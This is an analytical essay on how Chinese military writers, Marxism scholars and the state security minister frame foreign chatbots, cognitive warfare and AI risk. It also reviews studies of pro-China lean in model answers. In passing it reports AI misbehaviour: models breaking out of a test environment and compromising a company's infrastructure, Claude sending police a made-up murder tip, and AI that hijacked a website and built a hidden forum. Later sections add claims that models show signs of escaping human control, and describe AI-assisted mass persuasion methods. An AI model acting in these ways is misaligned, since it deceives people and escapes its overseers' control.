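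These results do not refute Chen and Sun, because an answer can be more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English and still be unacceptable to Chinese censors. But they do suggest that a Chinese student who asks in Chinese gets milder answers than Li Siyu describes.

Other governments' media have entered the data too. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembles 118 million state media articles in 114 languages and finds that in some languages with little online text such media supply a large part of all web data, up to 17.8 per cent for Uighur. (The collection covers many governments, so that is not a measure of Beijing's share alone.)

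### Chinese and American models compared

Chinese and American models differ in their politics. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares how models rate political figures, and finds that differences between regions largely follow differences in their dominant languages. Its comparison of Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English therefore measures several effects at once. Training text, supported languages and moderation rules all vary by region, and their effects are hard to separate when companies keep their methods private.

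In the most recent comparison, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions about China and scored their answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). DeepSeek's R1 was at one end of the range and the American company xAI's Grok 4.7 at the other, but the two countries' models overlapped in the middle. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, answered "Yes" and listed the bodies that have documented violations.

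Most models were more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, and the gap was much larger for Chinese models. When Ozerov told models that they were working inside a company, some also gave answers more favourable to China if the company was in mainland China than if it was in the United States. This complicates the account in Nature a little, because part of the language effect may come from models adjusting their answers to the likely audience, and not only from the texts they were trained on.

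A Party scholar could fairly object that the zero point of the scoring is itself a Western choice, because Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China partly based on whether it shows the government in a good light "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". But moving the zero point would not change the models' ranking or the differences between languages.

In routine tasks, some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. This counts against the idea that such models are American agents.

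### Intention and belief

An agent acts for somebody, so Chen and Sun's word implies more than a tilt. The Huaqiao scholars say that a dominant country *can* poison training data, and Du and Hu that Western countries *may* exploit ChatGPT. Li Siyu goes further and says that the slanted answers are meant to deepen disputes over history and undermine national security, but does not identify the model or the country behind them. (The case that hostile forces use AI deliberately is mostly the work of military writers and security officials.)

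Developers can steer a model. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged a change to its software had pushed Grok towards a particular political topic, and that Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people after historically inaccurate results. Companies made these interventions, and neither case suggests an American policy on how chatbots should describe China. The team thinks Chinese state media's influence on foreign models has so far been indirect and unintentional.

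China is the clearest case of a government deliberately steering chatbots, because its rules require their output to reflect core socialist values. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes between biases that a model inherits from the society around it and restrictions that the state compels a company to impose. On the available evidence, ChatGPT's tilt against the Party is an inherited bias.

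The theory depends on these answers changing what people believe, but that is its least tested claim. Waight and colleagues cite a growing literature showing that chatbots can persuade, but their own studies measure the answers, not their effect on readers. The pattern they found does occur in ordinary use, since it held for 822 real ChatGPT prompts in Chinese that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Party. *ChatGPT in Political Education* (Song 2025) examines how credible students and teachers find the chatbot's responses, but people can trust an answer without changing their minds. To show that beliefs change, researchers would have to give comparable groups of readers different answers and question them before and afterwards, preferably again some weeks later.

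People in China who go to the trouble of using a VPN to ask ChatGPT about Xi may well have had doubts already.

Chinese and American scholars nearly agree about the neutral tone of chatbots' answers. Brandon Stewart, a co-author of the Nature study, told the New York Times that AI "disconnects the messenger from the message", and that people would react differently if they knew an answer came from People's Daily. Li, Huang and Gu worry about the same thing happening with Western messages.

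### Writers who want the tool for the Party

These writers treat concealed influence as a danger only when their opponents use it. Yan and Qin, of the school of Marxism at Xi'an Jiaotong University, write that generative AI can help teachers of ideology know their students better and fit the content of lessons to goals that are "personalised" and "implicit". Their teaching method relies on the same quiet influence that writers at the defence university fear from ChatGPT. Du and Hu also see classroom uses for ChatGPT, in the same article that warns of Western penetration.

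Li Chunyan, whose article in Study Times urged propaganda officials to use such technology abroad, wrote that understanding and using what underlies ChatGPT matters to China's "comprehensive strength and discourse right on the global stage", in the South China Morning Post's translation. "Discourse right" is close to the discursive power that the Huaqiao scholars feared others would hold, and Li Chunyan wants China to acquire it.

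The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has released a data set called WanJuan, or "ten thousand scrolls", which it designed to align with "mainstream Chinese values". According to Christian Daily International, it covers subjects from law to sport and is available in Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese as well as Chinese. China's National Data Administration wants the country to be a leading data exporter by 2028. Developers abroad who train on WanJuan will take in selected values along with the facts. This is the first step of the Marxism schools' argument, except that China supplies the data.

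### When Chinese models are the accused

China Daily's *Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm* (October 2026), a signed commentary by Li Yang, answered a Guardian article that had warned Britain against cheap Chinese AI. Li Yang accused the article's author of Cold War prejudice and of assuming that American technology comes with good intentions. Safety concerns should rest on technological evidence, Li Yang wrote, and there was plenty of it against American companies. Li Yang cited OpenAI models that had broken out of a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, and Anthropic's Claude, which had sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder. The commentary called sorting technology by origin "ideology masquerading as consumer protection".

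The commentary is in tension with the newspaper's 2023 warning about ChatGPT, though the two do not directly contradict each other. Li Yang wrote mostly about security and surveillance, and the reporters mostly about political content. The pieces also had different authors, and neither carries much authority as a statement of the Party's position. But Li Yang's standard is sound, and the 2023 video does not meet it. The video drew a conclusion about Washington from one answer, largely because the chatbot is American.

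Li Yang does not discuss what Chinese models say about Chinese politics, although that is one of the more common complaints about them. The same month, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen had "no memory of Tiananmen Square". Li Yang's best argument, that organisations can download, inspect and modify Chinese open models but not ChatGPT, does apply here. Ozerov found that some modified versions of Qwen lean less towards Beijing, though the original lean can still appear.

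The Marxism schools' theory also gives British readers a reason to be wary of Qwen, though Li Yang would presumably reject that reason. Qwen's developers tuned it under Chinese rules, it answers in an even tone, and its users may absorb what they read. This reasoning applies to a student in Leeds using Qwen if it applies to one in Wuhan using ChatGPT. If Li Yang is right that a model's origin settles nothing, then Chen and Sun's verdict on ChatGPT also has to rest on comparing its answers in both languages with those of other models, including Chinese ones.

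## Cognitive warfare, from military writers in 2023 to the security minister in 2026

In 2023, Chinese military writers charged that the United States could use ChatGPT for cognitive warfare, weakening China by changing what its people believe. This was more serious than a charge of pro-Western bias, which a chatbot can have without anyone having planned it, because it also required an attacker.

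On 8 December 2022, eight days after ChatGPT's release, Zhang Zhiwei of a military college in Nanjing wrote in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), about what generative AI offers to those who start military action. Irene Zhang (2023) presented this and other articles to English readers in *The PLA on Generative AI + NYC Meetup!*. She notes that few Chinese civilians read such publications, but the PLA uses them to train its members.

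The earliest analysis of ChatGPT that she translated appeared in PLA Daily on 4 April 2023. Chen Dongheng and Xu Yan, of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, argued that developers decide a model's attitudes by choosing its data. Chinese text made up only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's training data, they wrote, so its cultural leanings were obvious. (The figure suggests neglect more than design.) They expected the chatbot to win people over by being free, convenient and friendly, like a "confidant", and then to give them "standard answers" full of American values. They compared this to how American companies had made the world dependent on their operating systems.

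Mao Weihao, who teaches at the PLA's Army Command College, went further in the same newspaper on 13 April. He wrote that an attacker could use ChatGPT to read the public mood, invent false statements, divide a society and even bring down its government. To connect this with the US military, Mao cited a 2020 report on AI in military command by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. But the use he cited from it, extracting intelligence from speech and text and passing it to commanders, is very different from overthrowing a government with propaganda.

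A day later the columnist Wang Wenbo wrote for a wider audience at Jun Zhengping Studio, the army's social media brand. Wang tied America's pursuit of technological supremacy to the export of its values. The CIA had announced plans to use generative AI for intelligence work, and Wang took this as an admission that it would also use the technology for "colour revolutions", the popular uprisings that Beijing blames on Western backing. Wang then used Japan's 1937 invasion of China to argue that countries that fall a technological generation behind get beaten.

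Wang's main precedent is false. Wang wrote that Reuters had released thirty deepfake videos during the tension between India and Pakistan in 2019, but the agency had found and reported them. Other Chinese outlets reported this correctly, and Irene Zhang suspects that Wang changed the verb deliberately.

### A weapon for China too

Several military writers wanted China to have the same tools so that it would not fall behind. On 21 March, Huang Yanlong and two colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology described in PLA Daily how algorithms could steer a population. The operator collects data on people, sorts them into groups, sends each group material suited to it, and adjusts the next round according to how their behaviour changes. The three writers attributed parts of this to "foreign militaries". Irene Zhang points out that they did not say whether they expected China to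 be a target of such methods or to use them.

Wang Ligong and He Bing were plainer in their PLA Daily article of 9 May, which advised China to speak first, appeal to the audience's feelings, take an indirect approach and mix truth with falsehood so that the enemy could not easily check the claims. They cited ChatGPT as proof that AI was changing the world, and proposed profiling individual opponents to send them "mind-impacting products" that would change their attitudes to a war.

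These articles are fair evidence that officers were discussing offensive use, but they do not show that any unit had adopted the plan. The same caution applies to what the army's writers said about the Americans, who were also discussing the technology in public.

### American operations, alleged and reported

In a 2023 article, Guo Yonghu and Zhang Hanyu, of the school of Marxism at Jilin University, tried to show that American cognitive warfare was already under way. The article appeared in a journal of the United Front, the network through which the Party extends its influence. Crain translated long excerpts from it in *America's Cognitive Warfare Against China*.

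Their most specific case is from 1959. They write that after the uprising in Tibet, the US Information Agency spread a distorted account around the world and the CIA helped pay for a hostile book. For recent years, they rely heavily on public American statements, such as a White House strategy paper, an admiral's speech and a Pentagon official's remarks at a seminar. If such criticism counts as warfare, so does most foreign comment on China. They also claim that the 2022 US National Security Strategy put cognitive warfare on a par with physical combat, which Crain found hard to reconcile with the document's wording.

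The two authors write that if the United States uses ChatGPT for cognitive operations, anti-China messages will penetrate further. They already object to its answers, which they think support American vilification of China. They want an "ideological security firewall" with better filtering, software that scans foreign social media for criticism of China so that officials can respond at once, and more research on AI as a "force multiplier".

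Reuters provided better evidence of American operations. It reported in 2024 that the CIA began using false online identities in 2019 to criticize Xi's government, and that the US military had used fake accounts to disparage a Chinese Covid vaccine to people in the Philippines. The suspicion behind the Chinese articles is therefore reasonable, but both campaigns began before ChatGPT existed and did not depend on it.

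### From persuasion to volume

In *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* ("The impact of generative AI on international security," 2025), Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University discuss what AI might add to cognitive warfare. They give more weight to the number of messages an attacker can produce than to the chatbot's answers.

Jia and Wang argue that, until recently, people had to write the material for cognitive warfare. A professional text or video took hours or days to make, and its makers could not tell in advance whether it would work. Social media sped up delivery but not production, which Jia and Wang compare to mounting a Napoleonic cannon on a starship. With a generative model, they argue, one person can produce usable material in minutes from simple prompts.

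They expect two consequences. One is a kind of evolution, in which an attacker can release thousands of versions of a story and audiences choose which to pass on. Most versions die out, and the few that suit a particular nationality or class keep spreading. They give the example of the US Navy secretary's remark in 2023 that China builds its warships with "slave labour". They consider it a crude falsehood that persuaded almost nobody, but they think that with AI an attacker could flood social media with variants until some caught on.

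The other consequence is long-lasting pollution. False and worthless text crowds out good information, and some of it reappears in the answers of later models that trained on it or retrieved it in a search. Fake accounts also become harder to spot because they no longer repeat the same few sentences, and officials may mistake their posts for public opinion.

Jia and Wang tested part of this on 10 February 2025. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, for ten short false reports that scientists had found evidence of alien life. It wrote them with invented data, institutions and interviews, but labelled them as fiction because the researchers had promised not to publish them. Nobody assessed whether the reports were convincing, so the test shows only that the material is easy to make.

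They also cite an experiment in which Zeng Qinghuai and Mao Weizhun gave ChatGPT summaries of 173 American foreign policy actions since 1950, from sanctions to military interventions, and asked it to summarise each one and explain the motives behind it. ChatGPT's responses made the United States look more justified and its opponents worse than the original texts did. Asking for motives probably encourages some of this slant, since governments usually describe their own motives favourably.

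Jia and Wang concede in the article that one strand of Western propaganda, attacks on the Party's version of history, has had less and less effect in China over the past decade. If so, their case depends on AI making a failing method work, and they give no measurements of whether it does.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, gave the argument much more authority on 13 September 2026, when the CAC's magazine China Cyberspace published his article on AI. Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, has translated the article, whose title calls for a "strong security barrier" around AI. Chen runs the ministry responsible for both foreign intelligence and the secret police. The Chinese text of Chen's article sets out six risks:

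| Risk | Whom or what Chen blames | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives | Deepfakes, AI-written posts, automated accounts |
| Cyberattack | Some countries and organisations | Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign spy agencies and careless Chinese users | Web crawlers, profiling, foreign AI products |
| Unequal development | Unnamed countries with a lead in AI | Trade blacklists, export controls, closed systems |
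| Social governance | The technology itself, and laws that lag behind it | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear liability |
| Warfare | Competition between armies | The conflict of the United States and Israel with Iran |

Under the first heading, Chen writes that hostile forces use generative AI to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, spread harmful information and set people against one another. He calls this public opinion warfare and cognitive warfare, and says it directly threatens China's "political security, institutional security and ideological security". He does not identify the hostile forces or describe any incident.

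Chen is more specific about cyberattacks. He names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI now makes it faster to find software flaws and write programs that exploit them, and he worries about China's critical infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he does not allege that anyone has used either model against China. The cyberattack risk is among the better supported of the six, since the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had issued a similar warning in June.

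Chen brings up foreign chatbots, which had alarmed China Daily in 2023, when he discusses espionage. He complains that Chinese users send sensitive material abroad by entering it into foreign AI products, whereas the worry in 2023 was about what ChatGPT told its users. He also warns that outsiders could take remote control of devices running open-source AI agents, including one nicknamed "Lobster" that became popular in early 2026.

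Chen's remedies are mostly administrative, according to China Daily's summary in *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He wants coordination between departments, stricter security reviews, and a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. He also calls for research on chips and basic software, and for faster work on laws on AI development and use. He opposes "technological barriers" between countries but does not discuss China's own barriers to foreign chatbots.

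A Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), noted that Chen sees AI risk mainly in terms of political control, technological independence, foreign threats and rivalry, which are his ministry's concerns. A security minister also has an interest in describing threats that call for more monitoring, though those threats may still be real.

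### What a ban on ChatGPT can stop

Keeping ChatGPT out of China addresses the military writers' 2023 fear fairly well. Some people will use a VPN, but most will get approved answers from Doubao or another permitted chatbot.

It does very little about the fear that Chen puts first. Suppose someone in Taipei wants to spread a rumour about a bank failure in Henan. They can download an open Chinese model, run it on a private computer and have it write a thousand posts in fluent mainland Chinese. No Chinese regulator reviews that use, and the model's country of origin makes no difference. Getting the posts in front of readers in Henan is harder, because Chinese platforms tie accounts to verified identities and delete unwelcome material. China had these controls on distribution long before ChatGPT, and they protect the Party against mass-produced rumours much better than controls on chatbots do.

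The required technology has also become more ordinary. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 objected to countries using a lead in AI to manipulate opinion in other countries. The attackers in Chen's first risk don't need a lead if they have a motive and a cheap model.

The change between 2023 and 2026 partly reflects who was speaking. Mao and Wang Wenbo had already mentioned false statements and deepfakes, and scholars at the schools of Marxism were still writing about ChatGPT's values in 2026. But the minister's list, which does not include the slant of a foreign chatbot's answers, is a better guide to what the security services want to do next.

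### Operations that companies have traced

OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models give the kind of detail that Chen leaves out. In May 2024 the company described how Spamouflage, a long-running propaganda network from China, had used OpenAI's models to study social media and write posts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. In June 2025 it reported on a group, probably Chinese, that wrote posts and then replied to them to make them look popular. Some of the group's comments attacked a Taiwanese game about resisting the Party. The group also had ChatGPT draft a performance review of its work. The operation against American data centres, which OpenAI described in June 2026, used the same general method.

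The operators were linked to China, but they used the method Chen describes, posting cheaply produced text in bulk through false accounts. OpenAI generally found that such campaigns reached few real people, which should also temper fears about their use against China.

The reports don't show which government does more of this. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, and an American agency running a covert campaign would probably not use an account that the company would expose. The published record does show that people linked to China have used generative AI in this way. The evidence in these Chinese texts that hostile forces use it against China consists of predictions, a test about aliens and a minister's statement.

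Chen also does not mention China's own cyber operations. According to Martin, Anthropic reported days before Chen's article appeared that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to hunt for software flaws and had found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. Two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, so it is not clear that the state ran the group.

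### Loss of control

The danger that AI systems might escape human control also became prominent in official texts during 2026. Chen Dongheng and Xu Yan had already mentioned "loss of control" briefly in their PLA Daily article of April 2023, before returning to the subject of American manipulation. On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, according to a Xinhua commentary two days later.

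On 14 September, the day after Chen's article, the CAC released a new version of its AI governance framework. It focuses on autonomous agents and on AI in physical machines such as robots, and identifies loss of control as a core risk, Martin reports. The framework is nonbinding guidance for companies. That same week, China News Service published a State Security Ministry account of AI that had "hijacked" a website and secretly built an "underground forum" there. In November, an essay in Qiushi warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that runaway improvement in AI could threaten human survival.

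A Chinese model can escape its operators' control as easily as an American one, so neither banning foreign chatbots nor testing models for core socialist values offers much protection against this. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's great fear of AI"; Puel, 2026) presents China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. But human control of AI is different from Party control. In Chen's first risk, the Party's problem is that it does not control the people who spread the rumours, even though they fully control their AI.
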